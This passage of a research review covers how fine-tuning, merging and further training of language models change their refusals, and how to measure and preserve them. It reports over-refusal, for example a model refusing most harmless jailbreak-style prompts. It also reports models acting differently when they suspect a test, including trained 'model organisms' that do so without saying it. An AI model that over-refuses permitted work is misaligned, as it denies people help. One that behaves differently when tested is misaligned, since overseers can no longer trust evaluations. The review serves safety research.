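Six of the nine derivatives became less safe and three became safer. The median change was a loss of 2.0 points. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, which is higher than you would expect from the figures here, largely because they count the pretrained model as a derivative.

Only Vikhr-Instruct became clearly safer than its parent without refusing many more harmless prompts. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest safety gain, but it also became much more likely to refuse harmless prompts, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts of any kind. The code-instruct and CyberXP_Agent models became slightly less safe but answered many more harmless prompts.

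The largest loss among the Llama derivatives may also come from comparing a model with the wrong parent. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 14.2 points below the Instruct model on safety, 29.9 points below it on resisting cyber misuse and 12.5 points below it on general ability. The pretrained model trailed the Instruct model by similar margins of 17.5, 34.5 and 13.5 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO may therefore have started from the pretrained model, although similar scores don't prove it.

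The two deliberately unsafe models are a useful check on the safety score. One had its refusals removed and the other was trained on harmful data, yet their scores fell by only 1.9 and 2.7 points. Either these changes had little effect, or the score is not very sensitive to lost refusals, possibly because models this small often give answers too poor for a judge to call harmful.

Controlled training weakens refusals more consistently than the training behind public derivatives. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on harmless data from up to five fields, including medicine and law, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less than their parents. Public derivatives come from many recipes, and some include safety data, which may be why more of them improved.

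Inspecting a derivative's internals can't replace these tests. Han and Takahashi compared each model's refusal direction with its parent's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Values for the Llama group ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but were only weakly related to the overall drop in scores. Sushi-Coder's direction was close to its parent's even though its safety score fell by 13.5 points.

### Medical models

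Medical derivatives have received more attention than most other derivatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. The table shows the share of queries that drew unsafe content from two chat models and models related to them. The derivatives all specialize in medicine except the FuseChat models, which are general assistants.

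| Model | Related chat model | Unsafe replies, chat model | Unsafe replies, derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 22.6% |
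| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 26.9% |

All six derivatives gave more unsafe replies than the chat models. Li and colleagues present UltraMedical as the clearest example of damage from fine-tuning, and 47.5% of its replies included harmful instructions that someone could act on. But its name doesn't show whether it started from the Instruct model or the pretrained one. The first model in the table is better evidence because its name suggests it started from the Instruct version. Its rate of unsafe replies tripled, which is unlikely to be chance with 1,100 queries, but remained low.

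Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful commands, such as pushing a patient out of bed. They compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was again safer than its counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Results for Google's MedGemma depended on its size.

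The two tests measure different abilities, so a derivative that passes one could still fail the other. Answering a question about poisons draws on medical knowledge, while controlling the robot requires choosing actions and writing them in a fixed format. A model could look safer on the robot test because it is worse at issuing commands, as happened with some web agents before they were trained. Nakao and Takemoto also tested harmless commands, which helps identify models that refuse everything.

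### Merged models

Merging can preserve refusals if all the models being combined have them. A common method starts from a shared parent and adds a portion of what each derivative learned:

Merged weights = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θᵢ are the weights of the parent and of derivative i, and λᵢ sets how much of that derivative's change to include. If the parent is a safety-trained chat model, the combined model keeps the parent's refusals unless the added changes disrupt them.

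The few direct tests suggest that derivatives still refuse plain harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) combined five specialized Llama 2 models in all ten pairs, and the average attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.0 at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, those tests used no jailbreaks, and a derivative can keep refusing plain requests after it stops refusing many jailbreaks, as Nemotron did.

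When derivatives are merged, the size of each one's weight changes also matters. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse everything with one trained to classify prompts. The refusal model's weight changes were four to five times as large as the classifier's in each layer, and the merged models kept refusing but largely lost the ability to classify. A large change toward compliance could presumably weaken refusals in the same way. The paper cites 2024 work by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging one misaligned model with safe ones can compromise the result.

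Developers sometimes merge a chat model with its own pretrained version, for example to make its confidence better match its accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the pretrained model's share of the merge grew, scores on a toxic-text safety test fell until they leveled off near the pretrained model's score. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, since the pretrained model is already public. That may be true for someone seeking a harmful model, but a developer could still wrongly expect the merged model to be as safe as the chat model.

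The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that merging can also reverse safety losses from fine-tuning. It recommends testing each merged model directly, including with adversarial prompts.

### What the makers disclose

The developers of the two best-known derivatives here published detailed results, but none that would reveal a loss of refusals. NVIDIA's main model card compares Nemotron with its parent on three tests of helpfulness and gives no safety scores. It links to separate pages on safety and other topics, and in it NVIDIA tells developers to ensure that the model meets their industry's requirements. The card also lists four models fine-tuned from Nemotron, which may have inherited its weakness to jailbreaks without their makers knowing.

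Teknium and colleagues compare Hermes 3 with Meta's Instruct models on 17 benchmarks, none of which tests refusals. But they say they filtered refusals out of the training data, so a careful reader would expect Hermes 3 to refuse less often.

Among smaller projects, a safety note in the documentation does not reliably predict how a model behaves. In Han and Takahashi's audit, some models barely changed while others changed greatly in safety, cyber misuse or over-refusal, whether or not they had such a note.

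A derivative's license terms don't show which requests it still refuses. For example, people who use Nemotron through NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-instruct* page must accept Meta's license and acceptable use policy, but that policy governs what people do with the model rather than how the model responds.

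## How much of the measured change is a change in behavior?

Large falls in refusals are mostly real changes in how a model replies, but test methods can create or hide changes of several points. A safety score can rise because the model also refuses harmless requests, or because it responds differently to prompts that resemble a test. Scores also depend on the judge, the test settings, chance and the model's general ability. In some models trained to answer with a single letter, misjudged replies seem to have raised measured harmfulness by more than 20 points.

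### Refusing everything looks safe

When Ettinger and colleagues tested other developers' models alongside Olmo 3, K2-V2 70B refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, more than any other model, but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. The average of those two figures is 52.7, barely above the 50 that a model would get by refusing everything or by answering everything.

K2-V2 doesn't refuse everything, though. Its XSTest accuracy of 87.9% means about 54 mistakes in 450 prompts, so it must have answered at least 196 of the 250 harmless ones. XSTest's harmless prompts are short questions with alarming words, whereas WildJailbreak's imitate the elaborate style of a jailbreak. K2-V2 apparently refuses most prompts in that style, whatever they ask for.

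Training only on harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of the dataset. With the full mixture, the attack success rate on disguised harmful prompts was 1.7%, and the model refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. With only the harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell to 0.2%, but the model refused 54.4% of the harmless ones. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into their safety training for this reason.

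A fall in refusals can mean that a model has become less cautious, better at judging requests, or both. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, helps separate the two. Suppose a model assigns each prompt a level of suspicion and refuses if the level is above some threshold. If the levels for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is:

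Separation = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not the separation. The table applies this formula to Ettinger and colleagues' WildJailbreak results.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Average score | Separation |
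|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 70B | 99.6% | 94.3% | 52.7 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 25.6% | 0.3% | 62.7 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 71.7% | 7.7% | 82.0 | 2.0 |

K2-V2 refuses more harmful prompts than the other models but is the worst at telling them from harmless ones. A model can also get better at telling them apart while refusing fewer harmful prompts. When DPO cut the 32B Instruct model's refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts from 83.5% to 51.5%, its separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 2.1 to 2.7, because it almost stopped refusing the harmless ones.

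Whether a developer should welcome such a change depends on how common harmful prompts are and how much damage each mistake does. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts in this style were harmful, the Instruct model would, at the rates above, wrongly refuse about 130 harmless prompts before DPO and 4 afterwards. It would answer about 2 harmful prompts before and 5 afterwards. Many developers would accept that exchange if the harmful prompts were requests for insults or crude jokes, but probably not if they were requests for help with weapons.

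### The jump from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had the same earlier training stages and the same data as Olmo 3 Think 32B, but about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. It refused nearly three times as many harmful WildJailbreak prompts, and the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

The separation barely changed, so the model may just have become quicker to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. That conclusion is tentative because the older model refused only about one harmless prompt in 250, so one or two more refusals would noticeably change its separation. The extra training could also have improved the model's judgment somewhat.

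Scores also changed on benchmarks other than WildJailbreak. They rose from 20.2 to 54.7 on Do Anything Now and from 73.5 to 89.7 on HarmBench. The score on StrongReject, which uses a different classifier as its judge, rose from 80.8 to 90.5, so a quirk of one judge can't explain the whole gain. Accuracy on XSTest fell slightly, from 93.9% to 91.8%.

### When a model suspects a test

Another possible explanation is that the newer model recognizes safety tests more often. Reasoning models sometimes write in their traces that someone may be testing them, which researchers call verbalized evaluation awareness. If that thought makes a model refuse, its test score will overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use.

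In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a joint study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom found that models mentioned a possible test in roughly 3% to 6% of their replies to safety tests. In those replies, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the others. Such mentions nearly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1.

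These figures suggest that verbalized awareness accounts for very little of the increase in refusals. If it rose from 3% to 6% of replies, and each of those replies was 18 points more likely to be a refusal, the refusal rate would rise by about half a point. Even if every additional reply that mentioned a test had switched from complying to refusing, the rise would be only 3 points, compared with the 46-point rise on WildJailbreak. Awareness varies between tests and could be more common on WildJailbreak, but it would have to switch nearly half of all replies from complying to refusing to explain the whole increase.

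In June 2026, Bharadwaj and Kirk traced verbalized evaluation awareness through the training of the Olmo 3 Think models. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), it was negligible in pretraining, rose substantially in SFT, fell in DPO and rose again in RLVR. The SFT data partly explain the first rise. On safety prompts that appeared in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the SFT answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the chosen answers in DPO and 1.6% of the rejected ones.

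The fall in verbalized awareness during DPO is harder to explain. The chosen answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones, so one might expect DPO to encourage such mentions. The 32B Think model's refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts stayed almost the same during DPO, although its verbalized awareness dropped sharply. If that awareness were a major cause of the refusals, they should have fallen too.

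#### Does the thought of a test cause refusals?

Prompts that look like tests may also be the most obviously harmful, so a model's awareness of being tested and its refusals could rise together without one causing the other. Researchers disagree about how much of the link is causal. Aranguri and Bloom found that verbalizing this awareness makes Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, refuse more of the prompts in FORTRESS, a set about national security and public safety. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed statements of this awareness in the reasoning traces of other open-weight models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this had at most small effects on the models' answers.

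The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful FORTRESS prompts, chosen because they elicited the most awareness. A judge model sorted the replies by what their traces said about a test:

| What the reasoning mentions | Share of replies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
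| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as whether it will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both kinds of test | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, about 10 points higher than the rate for replies that didn't mention a test. If awareness of being tested caused the whole difference, it could have added about 10 points, even on prompts selected to provoke that awareness.

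Some of the gap in refusal rates between replies that mention a safety test and replies that mention no test comes from differences between prompts. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave every prompt equal weight, the rates were 73.6% and 38.8%, respectively. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which sentences increased refusals, so that experiment doesn't settle whether mentioning a test in the reasoning causes refusals.

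Test awareness can also lower refusal rates. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that some models comply more readily with harmful prompts when the prompts appear to have no real-world consequences. A developer therefore can't correct a score by assuming that test awareness always makes a model look safer.

#### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Counting a model's statements about tests may miss part of the effect. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The classifiers distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones and correctly identified current safety tests as tests. The activations therefore contain the information the model would need to behave differently on tests, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

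A model can also behave differently in tests when its reasoning doesn't mention being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary settings was still 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Because the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the result shows only that such a gap can remain when the reasoning doesn't mention a test.

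Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to Olmo 3.1's gain. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the two versions on harmful requests from real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test.

### What the judge counts

The measured refusal rate can depend on how replies are classified, even when the replies themselves stay the same. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for abuse aimed at Asian students, and in one attempt it called the user xenophobic and said they should be ashamed. Their judge model correctly labeled this a refusal, but a search for phrases such as "I can't" would have counted it as compliance. Fine-tuning often changes a model's wording, so a phrase search can show a drop in refusals when the model has only started refusing in different words.

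Labels for refusal and harm also measure different things. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at a holiday dinner. The judge labeled both responses as compliant, but one was a bland sentence about the economy and the other was a list of crude insults. A toxicity classifier scored the first 0.04 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

Ettinger and colleagues scored Olmo 3 using two labels from the WildGuard classifier. They counted refusals for WildJailbreak, Do Anything Now, JailbreakTrigger and XSTest, and safe replies for HarmBench and WildGuardTest. A model that replaces refusals with harmless answers would lose points on harmful prompts in the first four tests but not in the other two. This may partly explain why the Instruct models' HarmBench scores rose during DPO while their Do Anything Now scores fell.

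In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on Alpaca with LoRA and judged the replies for both compliance and harm. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some replies were neither refusals nor harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, with compliance rising over five passes while harmfulness fell. Whether that model appears to have become safer therefore depends on which measure a researcher uses.

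The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but more harmful on 500 BeaverTails prompts that the team had selected for clearly harmful intent.

### When the model can't give a useful answer

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained the models on four tasks with checkable answers. For each task, they chose the version with the best accuracy, as a developer probably would, and tested it on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labeled harmful.

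| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

Most of the changes are small, apart from the large drops for Qwen3 4B and the large rises for both Qwen models after fine-tuning on ARC. ARC trains a model to answer with one letter, and the fine-tuned Qwen models often did the same when they received a harmful request. A reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime gives no help, yet Llama Guard labeled many such replies unsafe. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the models losing the ability to write a normal reply.

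The team recommends measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity can reveal that replies have become incoherent. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task. A multiple-choice version would test whether the ARC model picks a harmful option, which is closer to what it might do in use.

Some harm scores account for useless answers by grading how much help a reply gives. The StrongReject classifier used for Olmo 3 gives each reply a probability for every score from 1 to 5 and combines them into a weighted score, so a vague answer counts for less than a detailed one. Qi and colleagues' main measure, described earlier, has a similar effect.

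This solves one problem but creates another, because the result now depends on both willingness and ability:

Harmful replies = share of requests answered × share of those answers that are useful

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and 80% of those answers are useful, so its harm rate is 8%. If careless training leaves it answering 32% of harmful requests but only 25% of its answers are useful, the harm rate is still 8%, although the model refuses much less often. Training can also raise the harm rate without weakening refusals. If a model still answers 10% of harmful requests but the useful share of its answers rises from 40% to 80%, its harm rate doubles. This happened with the web agents described earlier, which completed more harmful tasks mainly because they got better at using websites.

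A harm score is the better guide to how dangerous a model is. Researchers also need the refusal rate and a measure of general ability to tell whether training weakened refusals.

### Settings and chance

A change in the system prompt, the chat template or even a single phrase in the prompts can look like an effect of training.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also affect how harmful the model appears in testing. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Fraser and colleagues tested fine-tuned models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

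Testing at temperature 0 would remove this randomness, but Ettinger and colleagues found that thinking models quickly degenerate at low temperatures. They therefore used 0.7 for all their safety tests.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's behavior less consistent. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on the same model, scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. The Llama model that called its user xenophobic in one reply wrote racist abuse in another reply to the same prompt, so testing each prompt once can't show how often the model writes such abuse.

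Because researchers usually send the same prompts before and after training, they can count how many replies changed in each direction. If b prompts changed from refused to answered, c changed the other way, and there are n prompts in total:

Change in ASR = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

Suppose that, after the later training, a model answers 40 of 440 prompts it used to refuse and refuses 20 it used to answer. The attack success rate (ASR) rises by 4.5 points with a standard error of about 1.8, so the two models probably differ.

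That calculation doesn't show that the training data caused the difference, because another run on the same data could give a different model. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, changing only the random seed shifted the result by up to nine points. A four-point rise in ASR from a single run is therefore weak evidence about a dataset or training method, even if the test is precise. Rises of 50 points or more, like some of those after full training on Alpaca, are far too large for seeds or sampling to explain.

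### What a sound comparison reports

A convincing before-and-after comparison includes:

- The exact checkpoint that the later training started from.
- Separate refusal rates for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in the same style, with plain requests and jailbreaks kept apart.
- Both a refusal label and a harm label for the replies, with a sample checked by people.
- The system prompt, chat template, temperature and length limit, kept the same for both models where possible.
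- Results from several training seeds and several replies per prompt, including the spread.
- General ability and the coherence of the replies to harmful prompts.
- For reasoning models, how often the trace mentions a test, and the refusal rates with and without such mentions on the same prompts.

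## What preserves refusals through a later training stage?

Including some safety examples in the later training is the most reliable way to preserve refusals. In one broad comparison, methods that did this kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 2% on every harmless dataset, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to as much as 66%. The main drawback is over-refusal. Other methods choose the training data more carefully, change the training objective, repair the model afterward, or start before post-training. Some of these work well, but the evidence for them is more limited or more mixed.

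### Adding safety examples

In an early test, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA and Falcon models on them with LoRA. The safety examples paired hostile requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of them refusals. Adding a few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with little effect on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

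These were pretrained models without earlier safety training, so the experiment shows that a few examples can teach refusals, not that they can preserve them. *Unforgotten Safety* is a more direct test. The team first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety prompts, half harmful and half harmless, so the model did have refusals to lose. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K or on Python code with several remedies:

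- DER (dark experience replay) keeps a small set of safety prompts and the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. Training penalizes the model for changing those scores.
- A-GEM also keeps safety examples, but uses them only to correct updates. If an update would make the model worse on them, A-GEM removes the conflicting part.
- LwF (learning without forgetting) uses no safety data. It penalizes changes in the model's last-layer activations on the new training data.
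- EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety training.
- MagMax merges models after training, as described below.

The table shows the ASR after training, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, and the share of task problems solved.

| Method | ASR after GSM8K | GSM8K solved | ASR after code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
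| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

DER and A-GEM preserved nearly all refusals with little loss in task performance. The small differences in task scores may be due to chance, since the GSM8K test had only 500 problems and the gap between 20.7% and 18.9% on code is three problems.

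DER's training loss shows how it works:

Loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored safety prompt, z is the list of scores from the safety-trained model, f(x) is the same list from the model in training, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Ordinary safety examples train the model only to repeat a particular refusal, whereas DER also preserves how much higher the safety-trained model scored that refusal than each alternative.

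The runs above used one safety example for every 20 task examples, but fewer may be enough. In a harder test, where 10% of the GSM8K data was harmful, DER's attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50.

In the same harder test, DER models refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. Some of this over-refusal may come from the original safety training, since DER would preserve it along with the useful refusals.

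#### Where the safety examples come from

Outsiders rarely have a developer's safety training data, so in *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each chat model write its own harmful requests and answer them. They removed duplicates and irrelevant requests, used a guard model to find unsafe answers, and replaced those answers with safe ones. These examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

The table shows the share of replies that a classifier labeled harmful, averaged over four safety tests and five fine-tuning tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

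| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Adding the BeaverTails dataset made three of the four models much less safe, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality examples. A developer who adds a dataset just because its name or description mentions safety can therefore make a model less safe. For OLMo 2, the only one of these models with public safety data, the self-generated examples worked about as well as the original safety data (0.5% against 0.6%).

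Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from correcting the model's unsafe answers. With the model's raw answers, the share of harmful responses was 5.9%, barely below the 6.3% without any safety data. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.6%. The method therefore gives the model some new safety training as well as preserving what it had.

Task accuracy usually fell by less than one point, but Mistral lost 9.3 points on a pronoun-resolution test and 4.2 on medical questions. Adding more safety data could also increase harmful replies. When its share rose from 10% to 30% in Llama 3's GSM8K training, harmful replies on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra examples add noise. Alternatively, the supply of corrected answers may have run out, since fewer than 10% of the generated examples had needed correction.

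### Choosing the training data

A developer can also leave out the examples most likely to weaken refusals. Goodfire's filtering of preference pairs, described earlier, did this for DPO. For SFT, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids examples with large gradients, which would change the model most. Its method first drops examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then trains on the 20% whose gradient size is closest to the median.

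They used LoRA to train three chat models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. The table compares their method with others. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, then average task accuracy, both averaged over the training stages and three seeds. O-LoRA keeps the weight changes for each new task at right angles to earlier ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
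|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.2%, 46.5% | 36.7%, 59.1% | 16.6%, 54.2% |
| Random selection | 31.9%, 46.8% | 31.1%, 58.9% | 11.8%, 55.0% |
| Medium gradients | 18.3%, 46.4% | 10.2%, 60.9% | 6.0%, 58.1% |
| KL penalty | 43.6%, 46.4% | 33.5%, 61.0% | 17.8%, 54.8% |
| EWC | 40.2%, 46.2% | 17.4%, 59.5% | 14.1%, 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 23.3%, 47.9% | 16.5%, 55.7% | 6.8%, 58.8% |

Choosing training examples with medium gradients gave all three models the lowest attack success rate (ASR) achieved with little or no loss of task accuracy. Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. Medium-gradient selection still left Llama with an ASR of 18.3%, and it needs 51% more computation. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients reduced the ASR further, to 13.3% for Llama, but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points across the three models.

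The large-gradient examples mostly had very short answers, such as a category or a single fact, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual style. Rewriting short answers in the model's own style might therefore preserve refusals with less compute, but Bach and colleagues did not test this.

Gradient size can also be misleading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that unscaled gradient scores tend to be higher for examples with short answers, even though those examples don't always weaken safety more. Their SQSD score corrects for this, but developers must first train two extra copies of the model to use it.

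### Changing the objective

A KL penalty did little to preserve refusals in the comparison by Bach and colleagues. On HarmBench, the attack success rate against Llama was 27.7% with the penalty and 27.8% without it.

One likely reason is that the penalty usually covers only the new training prompts, as it does in RLVR. DER applies its penalty to safety prompts, which may be why it works so much better.

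This can't be the whole explanation, because LwF also uses only the new training data and kept the ASR below 5%. The strength of the penalty may matter too. LwF lowered the GSM8K score from 24.8% to 20.4%, which suggests that it considerably limited what the model learned. The KL penalty had little effect on most task scores and may have been too weak.

Qi, Panda and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of each answer. This protected refusals well when the training data was harmful, but when it was harmless, gradually increasing the learning rate worked almost as well. Developers fine-tuning on harmless data should therefore try the gradual increase first, because it is simpler.

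### Keeping updates away from refusal

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri propose, protects the activations involved in refusing. It works in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, find a few directions in the model's activations that control refusals. Together, these directions form the refusal subspace.
2. Freeze all the model's original weights.
3. Train small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers as the model processes a prompt.
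4. Penalize the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace.

The training loss is:

Loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the edited one, so h′ − h is the edit. P keeps only the part of the edit in the refusal subspace, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the first controlled refusals. An edit of (3, 4) would have a penalty of 3², or 9, while an edit of (0, 5) would have none, although both edits are the same size. Training can therefore make large edits to learn the task, as long as they avoid the refusal directions. Du, Fan and colleagues used a penalty based on the same idea, but theirs protects a single direction and lets the weights change.

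The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA after training on harmless data. The ASR ranges cover three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 39%–46% | 5%–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 34%–39% | 3.5%–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MedQA | 33%–38% | 4%–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
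| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OpenOrca | 34.5%–39.5% | 4.8%–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

On these figures, RefusalGuard prevents most of the loss but lowers accuracy by two to four points. The protection appears to come from the penalty. In a separate series of runs on Llama, the modules alone (λ = 0) gave no protection, with an ASR of 41%. The ASR fell to 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while the task score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and 74.9%, respectively.

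However, such a low ASR is hard to reconcile with another column in the same results. After GSM8K training, 24% to 27% of replies from the RefusalGuard version of Llama received the top or nearly the top harmfulness rating, even though at least 95% of its replies counted as refusals. A real refusal should not receive such a rating. Compared with LoRA, RefusalGuard reduced the share of replies with these ratings by only about 13 to 19 percentage points, roughly half the improvement in ASR. The size of the benefit is uncertain until someone resolves this discrepancy.

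On harmless data, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compare RefusalGuard only with LoRA, so the results don't show whether it works better than adding a few safety examples. They also don't test for over-refusal, a natural risk for a method that holds refusal-related activations in place.

### Changing the system prompt

A much simpler remedy is to fine-tune the model without a system prompt about safety and add one when the model is in use. Lyu and colleagues recommend this in their 2024 work on prompt templates, which is also the source of DirectHarm4, one of the test sets for RefusalGuard.

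Leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at deployment can help preserve refusals, because a model partly ties new behavior to the format of its training data. Fine-tuning with the prompt trains the model to answer every request that follows it, which may weaken the prompt's effect. Leaving the prompt out avoids this but may lower task accuracy, since the model then works with instructions it didn't see in training.

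None of the comparisons above includes the system-prompt method, so it is unclear how well it works for newer models. Its usefulness also depends on the model. Fang and colleagues note that several prominent models, including OLMo 2 and Mistral, have no system prompt, and that changing an established one can harm performance or safety. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out, so the method suits a hosted product better than a public release.

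### Repairing the model afterward

Developers can also let refusals weaken and restore them at the end. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 to 50 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

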